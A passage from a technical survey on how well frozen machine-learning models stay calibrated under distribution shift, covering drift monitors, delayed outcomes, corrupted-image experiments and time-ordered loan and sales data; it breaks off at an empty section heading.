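A chart with a constant false-alarm rate will eventually give a false alarm. PITMonitor, which Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, introduces, instead limits the chance of ever giving one. It starts from the probability that the model assigned to values at or below the actual outcome. For a calibrated model of a continuous quantity, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor ranks each new one among all the earlier ones and turns the rank into a p-value, which is evenly distributed as long as nothing changes. A histogram of past p-values then supplies a factor e_t, equal to the number of bins times the share of past p-values in the bin where the new one falls. (It amounts to the payoff of a bet that the p-values aren't evenly distributed.) The monitor's statistic is

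M_t = e_t × (M_(t−1) + 1/(t(t + 1)))

where the added terms sum to 1 and allow for a change that starts at any time. The factor averages 1 on a stable stream, and it follows that M_t has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts.

Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams with a numerical outcome. It gave false alarms in 3.8% of them and detected the change in 96.2%, after an average of 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space. ADWIN, an older detector that adapts its window, did better on every measure, with 0.9% false alarms and average delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases, but it lacks a guarantee that covers the whole stream. Four of the other six detectors gave false alarms in more than 90% of streams, although Farran left all of them at their default settings.

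A monitor can have a guarantee against false alarms and still fail to detect drift. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) reports that a related monitor for a robot raised an alarm in 0, 3 and 9 of 20 runs under small, medium and large drift, so it missed 11 of the 20 large drifts.

### Any change or a harmful one

PITMonitor detects changes in calibration, including improvements, so it does not flag a model that has been equally miscalibrated from the start. Detectors that use only the inputs are even less informative about calibration error, because a model with f(x) = c(x) stays calibrated under any covariate shift.

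In Xu's simulations, the loan portfolios varied over time, but the calibration slope stayed constant and within the chosen tolerance. A standard index of input stability still raised an alarm on every simulated path. A chart of AUC, the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher prediction than one without it, raised an alarm on at least 99.75% of paths. Xu's own monitor of the slope raised one on at most 2.5%, but its median delay in detecting a fall in the slope to 0.55 was 45 months. On real mortgages, redrawing which loans were repaid early while holding the slope fixed reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in a regularly retrained model's AUC (95% interval 57 to 100%).

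Xu's monitor separates the slope from the intercept by taking the number of early repayments as given. Suppose two loans have predictions of 0.5 and 0.2, and exactly one is repaid early. The chance that it was the loan with the 0.5 prediction is 0.80 if the slope is 1, and 0.67 if the slope is 0.5. The intercept cancels out because it multiplies the odds for both loans by the same factor, so a fall in interest rates that makes everybody repay sooner doesn't trigger the monitor. A second monitor tracks the intercept.

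In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) test directly for harm. Their method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the current average loss exceeds an upper bound on the source loss plus a tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so continuous checking doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. In one simulation, the outcome rate rose slowly from 10% to 45%, which did little harm to the classifier's accuracy. In another, it rose slowly from 50% to 85%, which did a lot of harm. A detector that flags any departure from a stable stream behaved similarly in both.

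The method needs a loss with an upper limit, so it works for the Brier score but not for log-loss. Like log-loss, the Brier score can rise while the model stays calibrated, so after an alarm the analyst may try to fix a model that has no calibration error. When the population keeps drifting, the method tracks the average loss since monitoring began. If the loss is 0.10 higher in the twelfth month than in the first eleven, that average rises by only about 0.008.

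### Late and missing outcomes

All these monitors need outcomes, which may take months to arrive. Suppose a bank predicts default within a year. The bank can record a default in month 2 right away, but it can't count a loan as good until month 12. If the analyst scores every outcome that has arrived, the newest loans with known outcomes are all defaults, and the forecasts look far too low. Waiting until every loan in the window is 12 months old removes this bias, but the newest usable window is then a year old.

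If someone can supply outcomes on request, as a doctor can by reviewing a scan, a random sample is enough. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabelled signals, such as changes in the network's internal representations and average confidence, to decide when to request more labels. The labels then give an upper bound on the current error rate. The cases to label must be drawn uniformly from the window, because suspicious cases alone would not represent the rest. For a single check, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires about 600 labels for a margin of five percentage points with 95% confidence, and continuous checking requires more.

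Without any target outcomes, the analyst has to estimate calibration error from source outcomes, which requires an assumption about the shift. Under covariate shift, the analyst can weight each source case by its importance weight and compute a weighted reliability curve. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) tests the weights in a simulation where the inputs shift. Recalibrating a random forest without them raised its ECE on the target from 0.023 to 0.047, while recalibrating with them lowered it to 0.017. But large weights sharply reduce the effective sample size. If normally distributed inputs move by two standard deviations, the average squared weight is 55, and 1,000 labelled source cases give an effective sample size of only about 18.

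Under label shift, the weights depend only on the outcome, so there are far fewer to estimate. Popordanoska and colleagues estimate them from the model's predictions on unlabelled target cases. On image classifiers, their estimates of calibration error improved when they replaced the estimated weights with the true class ratios, so part of the error in those estimates came from the weights.

The estimated calibration error can depend on which kind of shift is assumed. For the bank whose share of freelancers rises from 50% to 70%, the same unlabelled applications give an estimated ECE of zero under covariate shift and 0.42 under label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) uses a weaker assumption, which lets the outcome rate and a few inputs change together. Under an unrestricted concept shift, no method can estimate the error from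 inputs alone, because c(x) can change while the input distribution stays the same.

Some methods avoid the weights by using the model's own confidence. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes Difference of Confidence, which uses the change in average confidence to estimate the change in accuracy. This is circular for calibration, because if the model's probabilities replace the missing outcomes, the estimated gap is f(x) − f(x) = 0 for every case.

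The method can fail badly, as it does with the factory's broken sensors. On ordinary readings, the logistic model has an average confidence of 0.86 and is right 86% of the time. At a reading of 2, the method estimates an accuracy of almost 100%, but the true accuracy is 50%.

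## Experiments with simulated and deliberately shifted data

Researchers who alter a test set themselves know what kind of shift has occurred, and they already have every outcome, so they don't have to wait a year for loans to mature. In the usual experiment, they train a model, freeze it, and compare its calibration on ordinary test cases with its calibration on altered or unfamiliar ones.

### Simulated classes

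In *Protected Probabilistic Classification Library*, Petej (2025) generated artificial datasets with 20 inputs and 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. Petej trained five kinds of model (naive Bayes, logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees) on 2,000 cases and tested them on 1,000 more. The last 500 test cases were altered to create covariate shift (by keeping only cases with a negative value of one relevant input), label shift (by removing one class) or concept shift (by swapping class labels). The table shows the average ECE of the five models without recalibration.

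| Change to the last 500 test cases | 2 classes | 3 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Restricted inputs | 0.057 | 0.180 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.088 |
| One class removed | 0.068 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| Labels swapped | 0.417 | 0.215 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.199 |

Restricting the inputs raises the overall average from 0.057 to 0.088, but the whole rise comes from the three-class datasets. Without them, the average would have fallen from 0.058 to 0.057. Logistic regression's figure rises from 0.043 to 0.045 with two classes and from 0.027 to 0.167 with three.

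Petej doesn't explain the jump. If about half of the original cases had a negative value, no input can have become more than 1.5 times as common. For the ECE to reach 0.167, the largest-weight limit then implies that individual errors averaged at least 0.11 before the shift. A linear model could well make errors that large on classes with curved boundaries, but the ECE of the other four models, including the forests and boosted trees, also rose by 0.10 to 0.19, to levels not far below those after the label swap. A peculiarity of these five datasets, or of the code that restricted them, seems a likelier cause than a weakness of any one model.

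Removing a class had a modest effect, as the earlier formula for label shift predicts for models that separate the classes well. With two equally common classes, removing one from half the test set raises the other's share to roughly 70%. If a calibrated model's mean prediction differs by 0.6 between the classes, the formula gives an ECE of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. For logistic regression, it was 0.088. (The random forest's ECE fell from 0.056 to 0.019, but the forest wasn't calibrated to begin with, so the formula doesn't apply.)

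The label swap had by far the largest effect. Suppose a calibrated two-class model predicts s for a group of cases. The outcome has frequency s in the unaltered half of the group and 1 − s in the half with swapped labels, so its overall frequency is 0.5. This holds for every s, so the reliability curve is flat and ECE is the average distance between the predictions and 0.5. The boosted trees' predictions were far from 0.5, so their ECE rose from 0.017, the lowest before the swap, to 0.456, nearly the highest after it. The effect shrinks as the number of classes grows, presumably because exchanging two labels then affects fewer cases.

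Small differences in the table mean little. Several of Petej's recalibrated models have an average ECE of exactly 0.000, which an ordinary binned estimate on 1,000 cases could not produce. The software apparently subtracts an estimate of the noise and sets negative results to zero.

### Rotated digits

Petej also trained a small network on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and rotated the last 5,000 of its 10,000 test images.

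| Rotation | Log-loss (nats) | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.152 | 0.071 | 0.020 |
| 30° | 0.277 | 0.126 | 0.024 |
| 50° | 0.691 | 0.266 | 0.050 |
| 90° | 1.525 | 0.449 | 0.081 |

Log-loss increases tenfold and ECE fourfold. Log-loss rises by about 0.006 nats per degree between 10 and 30 degrees, and by about 0.021 nats per degree beyond 30. ECE hardly changes at first, rises fastest between 30 and 50 degrees, and rises more slowly after that.

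Half of the test images stay upright whatever the rotation angle, so the table understates the effect on the rotated ones. The upright half can contribute at most the 0.152 nats measured at 10 degrees. The digits rotated by 90 degrees must therefore have an average log-loss of at least 2.7 nats, which is worse than the 2.3 nats from giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. By the convexity argument, if the upright digits had an ECE of 0.02, the digits rotated by 90 degrees had an ECE of at least 0.14.

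An ECE of 0.14 still looks small beside such a log-loss because Petej compares predicted and observed frequencies for every class, not just the most likely one. Suppose a network is always 100% confident and right half the time, so its confidence ECE is 0.5. For any one of ten equally common digits, the network assigns a probability of 1 in a tenth of the cases, where the gap between predicted and observed frequency is 0.5, and a probability of 0 in the rest, where the gap is 0.056. The weighted average is only 0.10. Petej's values are therefore not comparable with the confidence ECE that most image studies report.

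### Corrupted photographs and randomised advertisements

Most later experiments follow the design that Ovadia and colleagues used in 2019. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, both small by current standards. They then applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to each test set at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption got stronger, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty.

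They also used 37 million advertising records from the company Criteo, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs, to predict whether a user would click. To create a shift, they gave each categorical value some probability of being replaced by a random one, then raised that probability step by step.

The next table gives quartiles of ECE over the altered versions of each dataset. For example, the plain CIFAR-10 network had an ECE below 0.057 on a quarter of the corrupted test sets and above 0.288 on another quarter. Each ensemble averages the predictions of ten networks.

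| Data | Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
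| Criteo | Plain network | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Criteo | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Criteo | Ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

On the photographs, temperature scaling helped less as conditions got worse. For CIFAR-10, it cut the 25th percentile and median of the plain network's calibration error by about 60%, but the 75th percentile by only 38%. On the advertising records, it increased calibration error at all three quartiles. Ensembles did much better on the photographs, with a median log-loss on CIFAR-10 of 0.65 nats, compared with 1.12 for the plain network and 0.87 with temperature scaling.

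On the advertising records, the ensemble's median log-loss was 0.55 nats, against 0.79 for the plain network, a benefit that ECE alone would not show. About 25% of the records are clicks, so always predicting 25% would give a log-loss of 0.56. The plain network's 25th percentile was 0.58, so it did worse than this constant prediction on at least three quarters of the altered versions.

The Brier score helps to explain why the two measures disagree. When Ovadia's group split it into calibration and refinement, most of the deterioration was in the calibration part, and that part stayed lower for the ensemble over most of the range. Both the Brier score and log-loss penalise one large gap more than several small ones with the same average, and ECE does not. (Once the chance of replacement passed 60%, the ensemble's Brier score was no longer the best. Dropout, which averages predictions from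 one network with random units switched off, did better.)

Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort messages into ten newsgroup topics and then gave it messages from ten others. None of the original topics is right for those messages, so the researchers looked at the spread of the predicted probabilities instead of ECE. Only the ensembles were consistently less certain about the unfamiliar topics, and temperature scaling barely changed the network's certainty. In a similar test with DNA from unfamiliar bacteria mixed into the test data, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

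### Why temperature scaling stopped helping

Temperature scaling learns one number from unshifted data, based on how overconfident the network is on that data. Suppose a two-class classifier is 95% confident on ordinary images and right 90% of the time. Dividing its log-odds by 1.34 corrects this. On noisy images, the same classifier is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time. Dividing by 1.34 lowers its confidence to 84%, which is still 24 points too high. The right divisor for the noisy images would be 5.4, which could not have been estimated from the unshifted data.

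Temperature scaling can also shift confidence in the wrong direction. If a network is underconfident on ordinary images, the divisor is below 1 and makes every prediction more extreme, which is harmful once accuracy falls. This may have happened with Petej's digits. Temperature scaling made almost no difference to ECE at 10 degrees, but at 90 degrees it raised ECE from 0.081 to 0.092 and log-loss from 1.52 to 1.82.

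*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) describes a similar reversal in a newer generation of image models. Recalibration helped at the two mildest levels of corruption, but temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. After recalibration, the newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shift. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, ECE rose steadily with severity for every method, and standard recalibration did especially badly under severe noise.

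Another difficulty is that confidence itself becomes less informative. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) measured ECE separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images from corrupted CIFAR-10. For correct answers the accuracy is 1, so the gap is 1 minus the confidence. For wrong answers it is the confidence itself. Both gaps grew with severity, which means that the network became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong. A higher temperature would reduce the second error and increase the first. (This network was adapting itself to the incoming images, so a frozen one might behave differently.)

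An ensemble corrects some forecasts more than others, because its members disagree more about some inputs. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size alone could explain the benefit by doubling the number of filters in single networks. The wider networks were no better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks provided most of the gain.

### Natural shifts

According to *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), methods that train on aggressively altered images do well on synthetic corruptions but poorly on WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts.

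In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the shift arises from how people collected the images. Mammograms came from different scanners, tissue slides from hospitals with different staining protocols, and wildlife photographs from cameras in different places. In another task, models trained on photographs had to classify drawings, paintings and clip art of the same kinds of object.

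The group trained some models from random weights and fine-tuned others for each task from foundation models, which are networks already trained on very large general datasets. The fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated on shifted data, whichever recalibration method the group applied. In a further test, this advantage came from the earlier training rather than the models' larger size. Calibration still deteriorates under shift, but the size of the errors measured in 2019 is a poor guide to the size of those in current models.

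Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated single models most effectively by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data and labelling them as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data.

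Low confidence scores better on the textures, so including them raises the temperature for all images. In the example with two classes, suppose the divisor rises from 1.34 to 2. Confidence on noisy images falls from 84% to 75%, which reduces the gap from 24 points to 15. But confidence on ordinary images also falls, from 90% to 81%, and a model that was calibrated on them becomes underconfident by 9 points. The group found this kind of trade-off between calibration on shifted and ordinary data on five of the eight tasks. When they discouraged high confidence during training, the unadjusted models were better calibrated under shift on most tasks, but often worse calibrated on ordinary images.

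Ensembles of three models improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted data. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it to the average was usually better on ordinary data. This is plausibly because averaging calibrated models makes the result slightly underconfident, which hurts calibration a little on ordinary images but helps on harder ones. Recalibrating the average removes this underconfidence. Adding textures often made calibration worse for ensembles, perhaps because their confidence was already low enough.

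Calibration errors are much larger when the new images look very different. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) calibrated networks on their source data, then measured confidence ECE on both source and target data.

| Source data | Target data | ECE on source | ECE on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits from mail (USPS) and street numbers (SVHN) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.5% | 16.2% |
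| Art, cartoons and sketches | Photographs | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same objects | 1.5% | 55.8% |

The error depends heavily on the direction of the shift. In a separate comparison, Dong and colleagues trained a network on two of the three collections of digits and tested it on the third. Without calibration, one type of network had an ECE of 23% when tested on MNIST and 81% when tested on street numbers. Colour photographs of house numbers vary in background and lighting, so a network trained on them can handle plain digits on a blank background more easily than a network trained only on plain digits can handle the photographs. A symmetric measure of distance between two datasets, such as total variation, therefore can't predict calibration error on its own.

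### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Foundation models are not well calibrated under every shift. *Beyond Accuracy* tested 16 image networks, including eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven pretrained on everyday photographs. The study kept each network frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its output for each of four satellite-image tasks. It added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table gives the average ECE for each group.

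| Corruption | Pretraining | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite | 0.034 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Cloud | Everyday | 0.038 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Noise | Satellite | 0.034 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Noise | Everyday | 0.038 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | Satellite | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
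| Motion blur | Everyday | 0.038 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

This is compatible with the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared foundation models with networks trained from scratch. Here nearly all the networks are pretrained, and none were fine-tuned. The two groups also differ in design and size, so the pretraining images may not be the cause of the gap between them.

The curves for noise flatten at the higher grades because accuracy has little room left to fall. Averaged over the 16 networks, it was 15% at grade 3 and 8% at grade 5. When almost every answer is wrong, ECE is close to the average confidence, so it falls if confidence falls. The ECE of ViT-B/16 dropped from 0.73 to 0.53 between the last two grades of noise because the network became less confident in its answers, which were still mostly wrong.

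Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images per task, did not improve average ECE. At the third grade of cloud, the satellite group's ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Some individual networks changed much more. ECE fell by 0.066 for Prithvi, a satellite network, and rose by 0.069 for Swin-Tiny, an everyday network.

Ensembles helped less here than in the experiments by Ovadia's group. Each ensemble consisted of five linear classifiers on top of the same frozen network, so they all used the same image features and their predictions could differ less. The trade-off was more extreme when the linear classifier was replaced with a Gaussian process, which models uncertainty about the function itself. ECE roughly halved under heavy cloud but tripled on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

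Calibration on clean images barely predicted calibration under cloud. The study ranked 16 networks by ECE on clean images and again at the third grade of cloud, and the correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images, at 0.064, and the lowest under cloud, at 0.09. Clay's ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.50. This fits the argument that a network can have a low ECE on the source data because its errors cancel there, or because the data lack cases where its errors are large.

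### What these experiments show about cause

Corruption experiments give strong evidence that the corruption itself causes the extra error, because the clean and noisy images differ only in the noise. They show the same objects, have the same labels and go through the same frozen network. Since the labels are the same, class frequencies don't change, which rules out label shift.

Researchers can't control what changes in a natural shift. In four of the eight tasks used by Roschewitz and colleagues, class frequencies changed along with the scanner, the place or the style of image. The chest X-ray task, for example, combines a new scanner, a new population and a different rate of disease. An increase in ECE on that task shows that calibration worsened at the new site, but not which of the three differences was responsible.

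Even in a controlled experiment, it may be unclear whether c(x) has stayed the same. *Beyond Accuracy* counts its corruptions as covariate shift only if the label can still be recovered from the image. Under complete cloud cover, a forest and a motorway look alike, so the best possible prediction is the frequency of each class. The training data contained no such images, so there is no old value of c(x) to compare with. The factory's broken sensors were the same kind of case.

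The advertising experiment is different, because its altered records can look just like ordinary ones. Suppose users click on 60% of the ads with a certain category value, against 25% overall, and there are 100 equally common values. If half of all values are then replaced with random ones, half of the records with this value got it by chance. The click rate among them is (60% + 25%)/2 = 42.5%, so a prediction of 60%, which was correct before, is now 17.5 points too high. For a model that sees only the recorded values, c(x) has changed, even though no user behaves differently. Ovadia and colleagues describe their altered inputs as covariate shift, but even a model with f(x) = c(x) on the source would have become miscalibrated.

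A shift in the inputs alone can also be harmless. Petej's restriction had almost no effect on the two-class datasets. In a theoretical example from Dong and colleagues, the input x is normally distributed and its mean moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The model predicts 1 − 0.25x², and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. The model is miscalibrated, since at x = 1 it predicts 0.75 when the true probability is 0.5. But x and −x have the same prediction and the same true probability, and the shift only swaps how often each occurs. Calibration error is therefore exactly the same before and after, although the total variation distance between the two input distributions is 0.38.

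### How the scale of distortion shapes the curve

In most of these experiments, error rises smoothly from one grade to the next. How the researchers spaced the grades affects the shape of the curve but not its direction, provided each grade is stronger than the last. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the five grades of motion blur smear each image over 3, 5, 9, 15 and 21 pixels. Between grades 2 and 5, the ECE of the satellite group rises by 0.09, 0.09 and 0.07, which is close to a straight line when plotted against grade. Per pixel of added blur, those rises are 0.023, 0.015 and 0.012, so the growth slows markedly. Different widths could have produced a curve that bends upwards.

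The grades don't have a fixed physical meaning either. *Beyond Accuracy* adjusts the opacity of its clouds to each dataset and the strength of its noise to each type of sensor. Even the blur isn't comparable between datasets, because a pixel covers more ground in some images than in others. Averaging over datasets therefore gives a smooth curve whose horizontal axis doesn't correspond to any single physical quantity.

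The advertising experiment has a natural scale, the probability of replacing each value, but this scale can also be misleading. Each record has 26 categorical inputs, so a probability of 10%, which sounds mild, leaves only 0.9²⁶ = 6% of records intact. The other 94% have an average of 2.8 values replaced.

For rotated digits, whether the error keeps rising with the angle depends on how far the experiment rotates them. A 360-degree rotation returns a digit to its original position, so the error must eventually fall. At 180 degrees, a 0 or an 8 looks almost normal again, but a 6 looks like a 9, so the network is likely to misclassify it with high confidence. Petej's table ends at 90 degrees, where log-loss is still rising.

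None of these scales can be converted into time. A lens may lose focus over several years, or in an afternoon if someone knocks the camera. In a real stream, most images may stay sharp while a growing minority become blurred. If the sharp and blurred images themselves don't change, average log-loss rises linearly with the share of blurred ones, whatever shape the loss curve has when every image is blurred equally.

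## Models left unchanged on time-ordered records

To measure drift as it occurs in deployment, researchers train a model on the earliest records in a time-ordered dataset and score it, unchanged, on the later ones. The mix of inputs, the outcome rate and the relation between inputs and outcomes can all change at once in such records, so researchers still have to work out what caused any rise in error.

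### Telephone sales and electricity prices

In *Protected probabilistic classification*, Vovk, Petej and Gammerman (2021) used the Bank Marketing dataset, which lists 45,211 calls a Portuguese bank made between 2008 and 2013 to sell long-term deposits. They trained a random forest on the first 10,000 calls and predicted the outcomes of the other 35,211. To avoid infinite losses, they raised predictions below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered those above 0.99 to 0.99.

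The frozen forest's total log-loss was 7,185 in base-10 logarithms, or 0.47 nats per call. A version that kept the forest but adjusted its probabilities after each outcome totaled 3,953, or 0.26 nats per call.

The share of calls that led to a sale was 3.5% in the training data and 14.0% in the test data. Always predicting 3.5% would have given a log-loss of 0.50 on the test data, so the forest, with a loss of 0.47, did only slightly better than ignoring the inputs and predicting the old rate. It did worse than always predicting 14%, which would have given 0.40.

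To find out why the adjustment helped so much, Vovk's group shuffled the inputs among the calls so that they carried no information about the outcomes. The frozen forest then ranked successful calls above unsuccessful ones hardly better than chance. The adjusted version still did clearly better than chance, using only the order of the outcomes. The success rate rose steeply from about the 30,000th test call, and the adjustment followed that rise.

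As a rough calculation, suppose 8% of the first 30,000 test calls succeeded and 48% of the rest, which gives about 14% overall. A forecast based only on these two rates, with no information about the customers, would have a log-loss of 0.34, well below the frozen forest's 0.47. The changing success rate therefore plausibly explains much of the forest's loss.

It also explains an otherwise puzzling result. A fixed increasing correction can't change the order of the predictions, but the running adjustment raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.898. It did so by giving late calls higher probabilities than early ones. Over the whole test set, part of the gain is therefore better refinement, because the date of a call is informative. (When the adjustment received only every hundredth outcome, the gain was more modest.)

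Petej repeated the experiment in 2025 with 1,000 trees and without moving extreme predictions.

| | Frozen forest | With running adjustment | Always predicting 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss (nats) | 0.589 | 0.363 | 0.405 |
| Brier score | 0.118 | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| Accuracy | 86.1% | 87.1% | 86.0% |

The frozen forest did about as well as the constant prediction on the Brier score and far worse on log-loss. Its log-loss was also higher than in 2021, probably because nothing limited the penalty for its most confident mistakes.

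Petej attributes the miscalibration only "in part" to the change in the success rate, and the results support that caution. The adjustment could draw on nine correction functions, and the one that performed best over the whole test set adds 1 to half the forest's log-odds. It turns a prediction of 0.10 into 0.48 and one of 0.01 into 0.21. Under pure label shift, the right correction would have been to add 1.50 to the full log-odds, giving 0.33 and 0.04. The nine functions are a coarse set, but the one that adds 1 to the full log-odds did worse. So the forest's predictions were too extreme as well as too low. They may have been too extreme from the start, but the forest was not measured on unseen calls from the training period, because both experiments used all of the first 10,000 calls for training.

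The same doubt applies more strongly to another of the group's datasets, in which a model uses Wi-Fi signals to predict which of three university buildings a phone is in. A naive Bayes model made 43 errors on 9,937 later records, with or without adjustment. Before adjustment, it gave the right building a probability of zero on 8 of them, so its log-loss was infinite. Without those 8, the total was 2,305 in decimal logarithms, compared with 84 for all the records after adjustment. If the other 35 errors account for nearly all of the 2,305, the model typically gave the right building a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁶ on those records. Naive Bayes treats every signal as independent evidence, which can produce probabilities this small even without drift.

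For electricity, Vovk and colleagues used 45,312 records from New South Wales between May 1996 and December 1998 to predict whether the price would rise or fall. After training on the first 10,000 records, the frozen forest was wrong on 9,184 of the rest (26%), and the adjusted one on 5,846 (17%). A neural network and a support vector machine were each wrong on about 41% when frozen. Prices rose in 42% of all records, so always predicting a fall would have done about as well as these two models.

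Adjustment again helped after the inputs were shuffled, but perhaps for a different reason here. The share of rises changed much less over time than the share of successful sales did. If rises tend to follow rises, an adjustment that learns from each outcome would help even in a market whose long-run behaviour never changed, so the improvement doesn't measure how far the market drifted after the training period.

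### Loans from later years

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans that the American platform LendingClub issued in 2013, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The dominant change was again in the outcome rate, with the default rate rising from 15.6% for the 2013 loans to 23.3% for the 2016 loans.

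The models ranked borrowers about as well in 2016 as in 2013, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66. But their ECE on the 2016 loans was between 0.071 and 0.081, close to the 0.077 rise in the default rate. The mean prediction must have stayed close to the old default rate, so the recorded inputs did not lead the models to predict the additional defaults.

The group then added one constant to all the log-odds of each model, chosen so that the mean prediction equalled the 2016 default rate. ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.029, which shows that most of the error was a constant shift in log-odds. A lender couldn't have made this correction in 2016, because the constant depends on outcomes that arrived later. The random forests' predictions were already too extreme before the drift, with a calibration slope of 0.58 on held-out loans from 2013 and 0.64 on the 2016 loans.

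This could be label shift or a general rise in risk, which would look nearly the same. Because the models separate defaulters from other borrowers so weakly, label shift would produce an ECE of about 0.074. If the applicants were the same as before but each had become riskier, the ECE would be about 0.077.

Shoeibi's group also trained models on 2016 loans and compared them with the 2013 models on the same held-out cases. The newer models' AUC was only 0.008 to 0.016 higher. Their Brier score was better by 0.0076 on average, and a uniform gap of 0.077 would account for 0.0059 of that. These results gave little sign that the relation between inputs and default had changed in ways more complicated than a uniform shift. But the test wasn't very sensitive. When the group replaced some 2016 outcomes with artificial ones that followed a new rule, the test showed a clear effect only for random forests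 at the strongest setting, which changed 9.2% of the outcomes.

Borrowers may have hardly changed, because the dataset contains only loans whose outcome was known when the records ended, and this can raise the measured default rate by itself. Suppose 15% of three-year loans default, two thirds of them within the first two years, and 35% of the good loans are repaid within those two years. After two years, 10 of every 100 loans have defaulted and about 30 have been repaid. The default rate among finished loans is then 25%, even though the true rate is still 15%. The dataset includes neither the length of each loan nor the date of the last update, so Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the rise is real.

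Loans from only two years can't show how the error changed between them. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, followed a model over nine years, apparently on the same collection of loans. They trained boosted trees on loans issued before 2010 and tested the model separately on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. They treat AUC and ECE together as a path over time, and define its volatility as the average absolute yearly change in AUC plus the average absolute yearly change in ECE.

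| | Mean AUC | Mean ECE | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrated every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrained every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Retrained once, recalibrated twice | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

The frozen model's error didn't grow at a constant rate. Rahman and Tabassum set an alarm at the 80th percentile of its yearly ECE, which was 0.094. With nine years and a mean of 0.035, at least two years must have had an ECE of 0.094 or more, and the other seven can have averaged no more than 0.018. A straight-line rise with the same mean couldn't have gone above 0.070. Most of the miscalibration was therefore concentrated in a small part of the period. (If those years came late, unfinished loans could have contributed to it.)

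Yearly recalibration reduced the mean error but made the error less steady from year to year. Each correction was based on the previous year's loans, so it lagged a year behind whenever the default rate changed direction. Rahman and Tabassum suspect that isotonic regression also overfitted the noise in a single year's data.

A model with lower volatility can be worse calibrated. A model whose ECE rises from 0 to 0.08 in eight equal steps has a yearly change of 0.01, while one that alternates between 0 and 0.02 has a yearly change of 0.02 but is far better calibrated. The differences in the last column are uncertain. The 95% intervals are 0.033 to 0.078 for the frozen model and 0.036 to 0.118 with yearly recalibration, and the frozen model's interval doesn't contain its own estimate of 0.032. The intervals come from drawing years at random, which breaks up their order and makes neighbouring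 values differ more than they really did.

### Ten days of advertisements

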